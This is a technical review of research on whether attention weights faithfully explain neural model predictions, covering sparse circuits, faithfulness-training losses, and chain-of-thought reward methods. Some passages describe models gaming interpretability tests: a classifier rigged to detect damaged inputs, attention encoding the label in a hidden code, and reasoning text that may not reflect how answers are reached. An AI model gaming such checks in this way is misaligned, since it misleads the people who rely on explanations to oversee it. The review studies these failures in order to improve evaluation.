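The bracket-counting circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends almost equally to every position and averages a signal that is active only at opening brackets. A later head turns this average into a decision. The first head's heatmap would be almost flat, even though the head supplies the information the task needs, because that information is in the vectors it averages and not in the attention weights.

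This explanation also correctly predicted two kinds of error, which is a stronger test than ablation. If the model averages over the text, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets, while an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should make it use too many. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the errors on long lists.

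Sparse weights require much more computing power than sparse attention. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of comparable ability. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with layers that translate between them. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's prediction, though they call these results preliminary.

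Removing weights after training takes less compute than sparse training but may not bring the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a trained vision transformer made its circuits slightly larger. The circuits contained 7.3% of the heads and MLP units in the ordinary model and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned ones. Sparsity seems to help when the model can reorganize its computation during training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports sparse training, finding that people can individually explain many of the weights that remain in sparsely trained models, far more than in ordinary models.

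### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the pruning experiments on three English tasks. On two of them, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than an ordinary model. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then tested whether the circuits described what the full model did. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruning algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single neurons or channels) that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. It is some reassurance that the nonsense task required more nodes, but the algorithm can evidently assemble a circuit for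 a behaviour the model never learned.

In the full model, a head at the end of the sentence attended strongly to the person's name. The pruned circuit for choosing the pronoun contained the same head but none of the parts that compute its queries and keys, so the head attended uniformly. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only at names. A researcher who studied only the circuit would have missed how the full model finds the name.

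Circuits could also fail on new inputs. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero.

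Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Some of the trouble may also come from his choice to freeze unused parts at zero. This produced smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, but he now thinks averages might have given more faithful ones. Gao and colleagues say that freezing at averages is also an imperfect test. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activity with activity from other texts.

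The criticism applies less directly to the sparse-attention circuits, because Draye and colleagues rank components one by one instead of training a mask to find a combination that works. But they also tried both zeros and averages and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. Testing their circuits on prompts unlike the ones used to find them, as Drori did with the pronouns, would show whether the shorter list of heads still predicts what the sparse model does.

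## Can a training objective reward faithful attention directly?

Ordinary training rewards a model only for its output, so the loss is the same whether the attention weights matter or not. The conicity penalty and tying are meant to make the weights faithful indirectly, by changing the hidden states. A more direct approach adds a test of faithfulness, or some proxy for it, to the training loss, without using human rationales.

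### Machine translation

A translation model with attention computes new weights over the source sentence for every word it produces. But its decoder, which writes the translation, can often predict the next word from the words already written. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) give a Czech example in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. Their model produced "century" while attending to "sto" (hundred), but it still produced "century" when they removed all attention from "sto".

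Faithfulness was measured as the share of output words that change under three alterations of the attention weights. The first sets the largest weight to zero, the second makes all weights equal, and the third shuffles them. The shuffling test is lenient because it shuffles the weights several times, and a word passes if any shuffle changes it.

A count of changed words has no useful gradient, so the training loss uses probabilities instead. Let $y$ be the correct next word, $\hat y$ the word the model itself prefers with its learned weights, and $c'_k$ the context vector after alteration $k$. The loss for one output word is

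$$L = -\log p(y) + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \lambda_k \log p(\hat y \mid c'_k)$$

The first term is the usual translation loss. The second term falls when the altered attention makes the model's original choice less likely. It uses $\hat y$ instead of $y$ because a faithful explanation should also account for the model's mistakes.

Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.6 and chooses it, there is only one alteration, and $\lambda = 1$. If the word still has a probability of 0.5 after the alteration, the loss is 0.51 − 0.69 = −0.18. If the probability drops to 0.1, the loss is −1.79. Without a limit, the model could keep lowering the loss by moving that probability closer to zero. Moradi and colleagues therefore stopped rewarding the model once the logarithm reached −2.5, a probability of about 0.08. They also trained the model on translation first and added the new term afterwards,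 because training with both from the start went poorly.

The model was an LSTM encoder and decoder with two layers and a single set of attention weights. The table shows the percentage of output words that changed under all three alterations. Function words are words such as "of" and "the", and most other words are content words.

| Training term | Czech–English: content | Czech–English: function | German–English: content | German–English: function |
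|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 33 | 76 | 32 |
| Largest weight set to zero | 86 | 74 | 87 | 82 |
| Equal weights | 83 | 54 | 80 | 58 |
| Shuffled weights | 83 | 71 | 82 | 72 |
| All three | 89 | 82 | 89 | 86 |
| Entropy penalty | 73 | 33 | 76 | 33 |

Faithfulness improved most for function words, probably because the ordinary decoder had predicted them mainly from the translation so far. Readers could learn little about those predictions from the attention weights. The new term changed the model's behaviour to match the weights by making the decoder depend more on the source sentence. Moradi and colleagues note that one could exempt function words from the term if this dependence is unwanted.

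The entropy penalty in the last row rewards concentrated attention. In this model, it roughly halved the entropy of the attention weights but did not make the output depend on them more. The faithfulness term did increase that dependence, even though it made the weights slightly more spread out.

The evaluation used the same alterations as the training, so the improvement partly comes from training on the test. Training against one alteration helped with others, but unevenly. In Czech–English, training with shuffled weights raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%. The share that changed when the largest weight was set to zero rose only from 46% to 56% after training with equal weights.

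Translation quality did not suffer. Averaged over three training runs, BLEU was 20.4 for Czech–English and 25.21 for German–English, compared with 19.68 and 24.85 for ordinary models that had also received extra training. Moradi and colleagues suggest that the term keeps the decoder from relying too much on guesses based on its own output. These results are stronger evidence than the film-review results that rewarding faithful attention does little harm to performance, because a model can't translate without the source sentence. Moradi and colleagues left transformers for later work because attention heads may differ in faithfulness.

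### Several criteria for one language model

A transformer has many attention weights, which have to be combined before a training objective can reward the result. *IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) combines them with a module that gives trainable coefficients to the entries of the queries and keys, to the heads and to the layers, and produces one score per input word. The module calculates these scores alongside the prediction but doesn't feed them back into it, so a word's score is not the weight the model gives that word when it makes the prediction.

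Xie and colleagues trained the word scores for four properties. One is simulatability, the share of cases in which a second model, the student, makes the same prediction as the first. The student learns from the first model's predictions and word scores but doesn't receive the scores at test time. The loss rewards agreement between the two models' predictions and between their word scores.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are their two measures of faithfulness. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted label for the full text $x$, and let $t$ be the highest-scoring words:

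$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus t), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(t)$$

Here $x \setminus t$ is the text without those words. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction suffers when they are gone. Low sufficiency means that they support the prediction without the rest of the text. Xie and colleagues combined the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. With the margins they chose, their training losses simplify to

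$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \log\frac{p(x)}{p(x \setminus t)}\Big), \qquad L_{\text{suff}} = \max\!\Big(0,\ 0.1 + \log\frac{p(x)}{p(t)}\Big)$$

If the full text gives a probability of 0.95, the comprehensiveness loss reaches zero once deleting the top words brings it down to 0.35.

The model can lower this loss by ranking the words better or by depending more on the words that already score highest. The cut-off gives the ranking no direct gradient, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the same words at the top. Unless training works around this, the loss mainly changes how the model uses the selected words. Greater dependence on those words would still make the scores more faithful, as it did with the function words in translation, but the model itself would have changed.

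The last property, consistency, requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. Xie and colleagues measured it as the rank correlation between distances among hidden states and distances among word scores. The loss penalizes differences between two texts' scores, more strongly if their hidden states are close. Giving every text the same scores would bring this loss to zero without explaining anything, so consistency is at best a weak proxy for faithfulness.

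The table shows results for ELECTRA, a transformer, on SNLI. Each row comes from models trained for that row's criterion. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 91.2%.

| Criterion | Average attention | IvRA, softmax | IvRA, sparsemax | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.939 | −1.4 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.099 | 0.427 | 0.360 | −3.7 |
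| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.514 | 0.364 | 0.220 | −0.9 |
| Consistency | 0.211 | 0.336 | 0.357 | −6.5 |

Each evaluation measured the property that the loss had rewarded, or something very close to it. The competing explanations, such as averaged attention and LIME, were not trained for that property. The table therefore shows that training can make a model score well on a chosen criterion, but it does not show that the model's attention has become faithful in general.

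Models trained for several criteria at once did worse on each criterion than models trained for that criterion alone. If all these criteria measured the same underlying faithfulness, training for one should have helped with the others. Even comprehensiveness and sufficiency favoured different designs, with softmax ahead on comprehensiveness and sparsemax ahead on sufficiency.

The drop in accuracy also depended heavily on the criterion. Across the three datasets, training for sufficiency lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points, training for comprehensiveness by 1.9 to 3.7, and training for consistency by 6.5 to 10.4.

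Xie and colleagues compared the scores with human rationales for film reviews, although they had not trained for plausibility. Training for simulatability gave an AUC of 0.78, averaged attention gave 0.68, and training for comprehensiveness gave 0.62. On these reviews, a model trained for comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, therefore produced less plausible explanations than one with no special training.

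### Scores for words and a keyword target

Other methods give the model extra information about individual words instead of rewarding it for passing a test. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* proposes one such method, task-scaling, which gives each word a score that doesn't depend on its context. The model learns these scores through ordinary training on the labels, without a faithfulness loss.

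The simplest of its three versions learns one number per vocabulary word, multiplies the word's embedding by that number and adds up the entries. Another adds a small convolution across the entries of a single word's embedding, and the third is inspired by RETAIN.

The results for raw attention weights were mixed. In the simplest version, as in the RETAIN-inspired one, deleting the word with the highest weight changed fewer predictions than in ordinary models. With additive attention, however, the share of words that had to be deleted before the label changed fell from 44% to 39%, so the ranking as a whole was slightly better.

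Attention multiplied by its gradient improved much more, with the share of words to delete falling from 32% to 17%. On hospital records, the number of words fell from about 220 to 44. For BERT, the simplest and the RETAIN-inspired versions reduced the share from 52% to 29%, but the convolutional version increased it to 57%.

Part of this gain may come from the classifier rather than its attention. The paper compares scaled attention in the new models with integrated gradients and word deletion in the old ones, and scaled attention needed fewer deletions in 40 of 50 cases. But these two methods also improved in most cases when applied to the new models, so task-scaling may have made predictions easier to overturn.

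Accuracy mostly held up. On SST, the LSTM's macro F1 rose from 0.75–0.76 to 0.77–0.80, while BERT's fell from 0.91 to 0.85 in the worst combination of version and attention type.

In a second method, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, train a transformer's attention towards a list of keywords. The list comes from TextRank, an algorithm that links words appearing near each other and gives a high score to words with high-scoring neighbours:

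$$\sigma_i = (1-d) + d \sum_{j \to i} \frac{\sigma_j}{\text{number of links from } j}$$

The sum runs over the words linked to word $i$, and $d$ sets how much the neighbours count. After scaling the scores to sum to 1, Chrysostomou and Aletras add a penalty to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i \log\frac{\alpha_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the last layer's attention, averaged over heads, from the special position the classifier uses for its prediction. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when attention and keyword scores are identical. The best value of $\lambda$ was 0.001 or 0.0001, so the penalty had a weak influence.

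TextRank uses neither the label nor the model, so its scores can't show why a model made a prediction. Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped that attending to more informative words would make the hidden states mix information from different words less. They tested this by deleting words in order of attention. The table gives the average share of the text they had to delete before the predicted label changed, and macro F1 on full texts. The models were BERT, SciBERT (for the medical evidence) and RoBERTa (for MultiRC).

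| Dataset | Deleted: ordinary | Deleted: keyword loss | F1: ordinary | F1: keyword loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Medical evidence | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| SemEval tweets | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Unlike the losses in IvRA, the keyword loss did not directly optimize for this test. Attention improved on four of the five datasets but became clearly worse on AG News.

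Three other ranking methods improved on all five datasets, which again raises the possibility that the predictions became easier to change. The main results include one random-order figure per dataset, but a separate figure for the models with the keyword loss would show how much they gained from better rankings.

In another experiment, Chrysostomou and Aletras trained new classifiers on only the 10% or 20% of words in each text that received the most attention. On SST, F1 rose from 0.83 with words from the ordinary model to 0.87 with words from the keyword-trained one. With words from a model trained using an alternative loss that pulled attention towards equal weights, F1 was 0.82. The keywords therefore seem to have helped, since spreading out the attention alone did not raise F1. But a new classifier can succeed because the words are informative about the label, even if the original model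 didn't use them.

### Weights that carry the label

All these methods treat the weights as a guide to the content the model uses. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, show that the weights themselves can encode the label. For example, a classifier might always attend most to the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one. The next layers could then predict the label from the position of the attention, whatever the words were.

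To demonstrate this, they added the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" to every IMDB review. The attention layer took the whole review as input but could give weight only to those four tokens and the first five words. Because the four tokens appeared in every review, their presence could not be used to predict the label. The version that summed the weighted embeddings still put 68.0% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews. In negative reviews, it put 0.1% on "A" and a combined 93.4% on "B", "C" and "D".

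In effect, the attention layer had classified the review and passed on the result in a code. Such a model could do very well in the alteration tests used for translation, because moving the weight from "A" to "B" would probably reverse its prediction. The heatmap would still not show which words had made the review positive. The setup encourages this code because the first five words of a review seldom reveal much about its sentiment. The experiment proves that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in ordinary models, which can attend to every word.

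Bai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first trains the layers after the attention step with random attention weights, which cannot reveal the label, so these layers learn to use the content of the words. It then freezes them and trains only the attention. This prevents the attention and the later layers from jointly learning a code that signals the label through the weights.

The second remedy trains everything together but gives some examples more influence than others. Bai and colleagues assume an ideal distribution in which labels and attention patterns are independent. Under their assumptions, the importance of an example with label $y$ and attention pattern $m$ works out as

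$$w(y, m) = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of reviews with a certain attention pattern are positive. Training then weights a positive review with this pattern by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and a negative one by 0.5/0.1 = 5. After this weighting, the pattern alone no longer predicts the label, so training doesn't reward the later layers for inferring the label from it.

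Bai and colleagues tested both remedies on L2X, a method that learns to select a fixed number of words to explain another model's prediction, and reported better explanations. But neither remedy removes every shortcut. An attention layer with access to the whole review could still classify it as negative based on some words and then select a different negative word. The later layers would be responding to real content, but the selected word would not be the original reason for the prediction.

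*SEAT* (2022) aims instead for attention weights that remain stable under perturbation. It compares them with ordinary attention and with attention from adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately disturbed examples. Stability is useful because readers can hardly trust a heatmap that changes completely after a trivial disturbance, but it does not imply faithfulness. A constant heatmap would be perfectly stable, and a model that marked every positive review with "A" could also do so very stably.

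### Rewarding reasoning text that affects the answer

*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. A model may write a convincing derivation but reach its answer another way, so the method uses attention to reward reasoning that influences the answer. It does not try to produce a faithful heatmap of the words in the question.

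The method lets the model write its reasoning and answer, then adds a negative number to the attention scores of the reasoning tokens before the softmax. With the published settings, this number starts at −4, which multiplies each reasoning token's weight by about 0.018 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The model must then predict the answer with most of its reasoning suppressed.

Next, the method adjusts these numbers for 200 steps to make the answer likely again, while the model stays fixed. Tokens that the answer depends on should regain their attention, and the others can stay suppressed. The method uses the average over the reasoning as a reward and adds it to a reward for a correct answer. Reinforcement learning then compares eight attempts at the same question and makes those with an above-average total reward more likely.

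The published formula for the reward does not match this description. It divides each adjusted number by its negative starting value, so a token that stays fully suppressed scores 1 and a fully restored token scores 0. Höth and colleagues describe the reverse, a reward that measures how much of the reasoning the model needs to restore. The results fit their description better, because the printed formula would reward reasoning full of unnecessary text. Anyone reproducing the method should check the sign first.

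Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and compared it with a version trained only for correct answers. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of questions from many subjects.

| Task | Reward | Tokens of reasoning | Numbers, % of tokens | Stop words, % of tokens | Pass@4, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct answer only | 186.6 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 90.0 |
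| GSM8K | Correct answer and influence | 104.4 | 16.8 | 21.6 | 89.6 |
| MMLU | Correct answer only | 240.0 | 2.4 | 38.5 | 78.5 |
| MMLU | Correct answer and influence | 129.5 | 2.9 | 37.5 | 78.6 |

The reasoning became 44% shorter on GSM8K and 46% shorter on MMLU, with almost no change in pass@4. Pass@4 normally counts a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct, so it can stay the same even when accuracy on single attempts falls. The comparison also lacks a model trained with a simple length penalty, which might have removed much of the same filler without using attention.

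Höth and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the reasoning became more faithful. They treat influence on the answer as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and leave direct tests to future work. Their reward could encourage the model to omit signs of self-correction, such as a remark that it should reconsider a step, which would make the text a less complete account of how the model reached its answer.

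The model can also use the question directly when it answers, since the method suppresses only the reasoning. Two other methods prevent this. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) includes a version that stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while reinforcement learning updates the model. *CASE* (2026) blocks the same attention when the model generates its answer. It also trains the model on altered reasoning that leads to a different answer, to teach it to follow the reasoning it is given.

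Blocking attention to the question forces the question's influence to pass through the reasoning tokens, but not necessarily through their meaning. The tokens' hidden states are computed with attention to the question, so they can carry information that isn't in the written words, which is also a problem for word heatmaps.

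## Do the tests these models pass show that attention is faithful to words?

Mohankumar and colleagues conclude from the shuffling and erasure results that attention in a Diversity LSTM explains the predictions faithfully. But both tests act on hidden states, so a model can pass them while its heatmap highlights the wrong words.

### An encoder that stores words one position late

Take the text "an awful film" and three orthonormal word vectors, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles:

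$$e_{\text{an}} = (1,0,0), \qquad e_{\text{awful}} = (0,1,0), \qquad e_{\text{film}} = (0,0,1)$$

Suppose the encoder copies each word's vector to the next position, and the last word's vector to the first. The states under "an", "awful" and "film" are then $e_{\text{film}}$, $e_{\text{an}}$ and $e_{\text{awful}}$. Let the attention score of a state be 2.08 times its second entry, which makes the weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Let the logit for "good" be 1 minus four times the second entry of the context vector. The logit is then 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, which gives "good" a probability of 0.10. The prediction depends on "awful", but the heatmap shows a weight of 0.8 on "film".

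An encoder without the shift would leave every vector in place. The same attention layer would put 0.8 on "awful", and the probability would again be 0.10. The two models have the same three states in a different order, and a weighted sum doesn't depend on order. Any test that changes only the weights or the states therefore gives the same result for both.

| Measurement | No shift | Shift |
|---|---|---|
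| Word with the largest weight | awful | film |
| Conicity | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Probability after swapping the largest weight with another | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Probability after erasing the highest-weighted state | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability after deleting the highest-weighted word | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input for that word | −3.2 | 0 |
| Tying penalty per position (δ = 1) | 0 | 2 |
| AUC if an annotator marked "awful" | 1 | 0.25 |

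The conicity is 0.577 because each state has a cosine of $1/\sqrt3$ with the mean. Two thirds of random shuffles move the large weight to another state, so the median total variation distance is 0.55, a very good result on the permutation test. Yet deleting "film" by replacing its vector with zeros changes nothing.

A diversity penalty can't prevent the shift, because conicity and the label loss are the same in both models. The Orthogonal LSTM's constraint also allows it, since all three states are perpendicular. The tying penalty does discourage it. The squared distance between two orthonormal vectors is 1 + 1 = 2, so with $\delta = 10$, one of the values Tutek and Šnajder tried, the shift would add 20 to the loss, compared with a label loss of 0.11 for this text.

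Something similar has happened in a real model. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares a translation model's attention with word alignments from fast-align, a conventional alignment program. In a German–English example, all the alignment points appeared to be off by one position. The cause is unclear from the comparison. The encoder may have stored each word's information at a neighboring position, or the decoder may have attended a step early or late. In either case, someone reading the heatmap would have matched the wrong words.

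### Which tests reach the words

The permutation test and state erasure measure faithfulness to hidden states. Deleting words from the input measures faithfulness to words, as does comparing attention with gradients or leave-one-out scores. Human rationales and votes on heatmaps measure agreement with people. In the example, the rationale exposes the shift only because the model happens to use the word a person would mark. If the model had relied on "film", an accurate heatmap would have scored just as badly.

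Serrano and Smith ran their erasure test at the attention layer to separate that layer's effects from the encoder's, and described the test as the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet. Failing such a test is strong evidence against attention as an explanation, but the later studies mostly report passes, which are much weaker evidence in favour.

Word-level tests also have problems. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, how much changing the input would change the output, from saliency, how much the actual input contributed. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity. In the shifted model, that length is 0.4 for "film", because a different word in its place could have changed the logit a little. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector gives the saliency, which is 0 for "film".

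Gradients also depend on whether the attention weights are held fixed. Jain and Wallace held them fixed, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing the weights. For "awful", gradient times input is −3.2 with fixed weights and −4.5 when they can change. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues where attention on the tokens "A" to "D" revealed the label, most words in the review could affect the prediction only through the weights, so their gradients with fixed attention would be exactly zero.

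Saturation is another weakness of gradients, because a model that fits its data well may have gradients close to zero even for inputs it relies on. If only the final sigmoid saturates, the gradients of all the words shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same, but saturation inside the encoder can affect some words more than others. Integrated gradients reduce the problem, but the researcher has to choose a blank input as the start of the path.

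Deletion avoids gradients but creates unnatural texts. Without "awful", the example reads "an film", which will rarely appear in training data. Bastings and Filippova warn that the probability may drop because the input is odd, not because the word is missing. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, discuss two proposed repairs. One retrains the model on texts without the highlighted words, which produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. The other adds randomly masked texts to the original training data so that masked inputs are familiar, but the model being explained has then been trained with the test in mind.

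### What sensitivity to the weights does show

Tutek and Šnajder agree with Wiegreffe and Pinter that a model isn't necessarily at fault when its predictions stay the same after the attention weights are changed. If a review contains three equally damning words, moving attention among them should not affect the prediction. But they argue that a model is more interpretable if its predictions do change with the weights, because fewer alternative weightings can then produce the same output.

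In the example, the state that contains "awful" must have a weight between 0.68 and 0.99 to keep the probability between 0.05 and 0.15. Only about a tenth of all possible weightings satisfy this, whereas nearly all would if the three states affected the prediction almost equally. Jain and Wallace's original complaint, that a very different heatmap fits the prediction equally well, is therefore much weaker here. In the shifted model, however, every heatmap that fits has most of its weight on "film", so sensitivity rules out the rival explanations but leaves a wrong one. Tutek and Šnajder accept that the fragility results don't settle whether a large weight on a state marks an important word.

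The case for the modified models rests on state-level tests and on Mohankumar and colleagues' comparisons of attention with gradients and with extracted rationales. The Diversity LSTM improved on 13 of 14 tasks in the gradient comparison, which would have been difficult if it had moved every word's information to another position. The rationale comparison is less sensitive to small shifts. If the rationale is ten neighbouring words, moving all the weights one position to the right pushes only the last word's weight outside it.

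Jain and Wallace also found, on tasks other than film reviews, that attention agrees better with gradients when an encoder transforms each word separately. Kendall's τ rose from about 0.1 to 0.65 on the newsgroup posts and from 0.17 to 0.84 on bAbI 2. Agreement with leave-one-out scores, which don't depend on whether attention weights are held fixed, was also higher by about 0.375 on average.

### Large weights on words that count against the prediction

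Even a heatmap that marks the right words can mislead, because attention weights have no sign. A word may have a large weight and still make the predicted label less likely. To find out how often this happens, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, took the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight $w$, in absolute value, and removed it:

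$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}, \qquad \text{violation if } \text{sign}(w)\cdot\Delta C < 0$$

Here $f(x)_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the predicted label. For attention, a violation means the model became more confident without its most highlighted input. One restaurant review combined "good service" with "horrible garbage". The model classified it as negative, but raw attention could only give the praise and the complaint the same sign.

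The table gives the percentage of violations for attention and for three ways of combining it with the gradient with respect to the attention weight. VQA is a set of questions about images.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |

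Liu and colleagues conclude that an explanation needs to identify the direction of an input's effect. That is sensible, but their comparison suggests that violations also occurred because raw attention often ranked a poor input first. Like raw attention, the absolute gradient has no sign, yet it reduced violations slightly more than the sign did on Yelp and VQA and much more on AG News. It can only have done so by ranking a different input first.

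Feature attribution methods fail the test too. The violation rate for integrated gradients ranged from 4% for one image model to 23% for one text model. Most methods did worse as the models got deeper.

The test does not account for the size of the effect, so small random changes can count as violations. If removing the top input had no real influence in 62% of texts and the probability rose or fell at random, 31% of texts would show violations without any word seriously opposing the prediction. Some effects were clearly larger than such random changes. When a model answered "donut" to a question about what a girl was eating, removing the most attended tenth of the image regions raised its confidence by 0.12.

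Liu and colleagues averaged over three kinds of removal to reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs: cutting the word out and closing the gap, replacing it with a mask, and setting its attention weight to zero. Setting the weight to zero erases a state rather than a word, so in the shifted model it would remove the state containing "awful" and produce no violation. Masking "film" with zeros would change nothing and also produce no violation. Only cutting out "film" and closing the gap would produce one, by raising the probability of a negative review from 0.90 to 0.93. Attention times its gradient, the best explanation in the table, would still rank "film" first, because it scores the state at that position.

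Tests that average over many inputs can miss these errors. For a transformer that answers questions about images, Liu and colleagues found nearly the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores whether none or all of the sampled cases had such errors. Xie and colleagues had used these two measures as training targets, so a model could improve on both and still highlight an input that opposes its answer.

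### When a test becomes the training target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. Hsia and colleagues showed this with comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted label's probability when the highlighted words are removed. They added a second network to a BERT classifier and trained it to recognize whether a text was complete, lacked the highlighted words, or contained only those words. Complete texts went to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stayed the same. The combined model gave the predicted label a probability of 0 when the highlighted words were missing and 1 when only those words remained.

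The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews, with the top 10% of words highlighted. The macro F1 was 92.4 throughout.

| Highlighting method | Original model | With the added network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlighting scored better in the rigged model than any real method did in the original. The scores are accurate, because the rigged model does lose confidence when the highlighted words are removed. But it is reacting to the damage to the text, and it still classifies whole reviews the same way the original does.

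Training can unintentionally teach a model to pass these tests by recognizing when its input or attention has been altered. The comprehensiveness loss in *IvRA* rewards a low probability on texts with their top words removed, and a model could achieve that partly by learning what damaged texts look like. The translation losses carry a similar risk, because equal attention weights produce context vectors that the decoder rarely receives otherwise, and it could learn to change its output in response. Neither study shows that this happened. Deleting random words from the trained classifier's input would be a useful check, because a large drop in probability would suggest that it reacts to damage.

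Using a separate model to judge the highlighted words doesn't solve the problem. EVAL-X, a network trained on randomly masked texts, predicts the correct label from the highlighted words alone and is meant to detect explanations that merely encode the predicted label. Hsia and colleagues took each prediction and highlighted the ten words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data, without looking inside the classifier. EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy from those words, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. The researchers counted only a drop of more than 10% as detection, so these explanations passed. Words can therefore reveal a label well even when the classifier didn't depend on them.

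Results on tests that the training did not target are therefore stronger evidence that attention is faithful. For example, a Diversity LSTM is trained to have low conicity, so its better agreement with gradients is stronger evidence than its low conicity.

### Why not use saliency methods instead?

Bastings and Filippova question whether attention should be repaired at all. They argue that most of these studies are meant to find which input words mattered most for one prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods, their name for feature attribution, were designed for that purpose and, unlike attention weights, usually take into account the whole computation from the words to the output. Convenience is not a reason to prefer attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass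 through the network.

They are right about the shifted model, where gradient times input assigns −3.2 to "awful" and 0 to "film" without any retraining. They also cite a study by Ding, Xu and Koehn in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did in machine translation, the task for which researchers first displayed attention this way.

Pointing to the faults of saliency methods is only a partial answer. Bastings and Filippova concede that some of these methods are unreliable, that deletion creates unfamiliar inputs, and that a list of word scores can't fully explain a deep non-linear model. But attention weights over words are also a list of word scores, and have most of the same limits.

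A better answer is that the remedies change the model, whereas a saliency method has to work with whatever model it is given. If every state depended only on its own word, $\alpha_t W h_t$ would be that word's exact contribution to the logit at the given weights. If the states were also the word vectors themselves, gradient times input with fixed attention would give the same number. Tying moves a model towards this case, and Jukić and colleagues found that it also made attribution methods agree more. On this view, reducing the mixing of words is worthwhile whichever explanation one displays. A developer with such a model should still show the contributions rather than the raw heatmap, because they include the sign and strength of each state's effect on the logit.

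Bastings and Filippova limit their claim to this goal and this user. They consider attention's role inside a model a legitimate subject, and work on circuits, which traces the positions a head reads from, studies attention itself. They also allow that attention may help people who aren't developers, citing a study by Strout and colleagues in which people completed a task faster with supervised attention than with random or unsupervised attention.

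## How is attention trained to match human rationales?

In supervised attention, researchers train a model to attend to words that annotators have marked. This helped people work faster in the study by Strout and colleagues. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, report that people in that study also judged the explanations from supervised attention better than those from ordinary attention. This training directly rewards plausibility because it rewards agreement with people, but the model's predictions may not depend on the marked words.

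Most versions follow the recipe that Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, describe for BERT. Developers collect human rationales, turn each one into a target distribution $t$ over the words of its text, and read an attention map $a$ from the model. Training then minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}(a, t)$$

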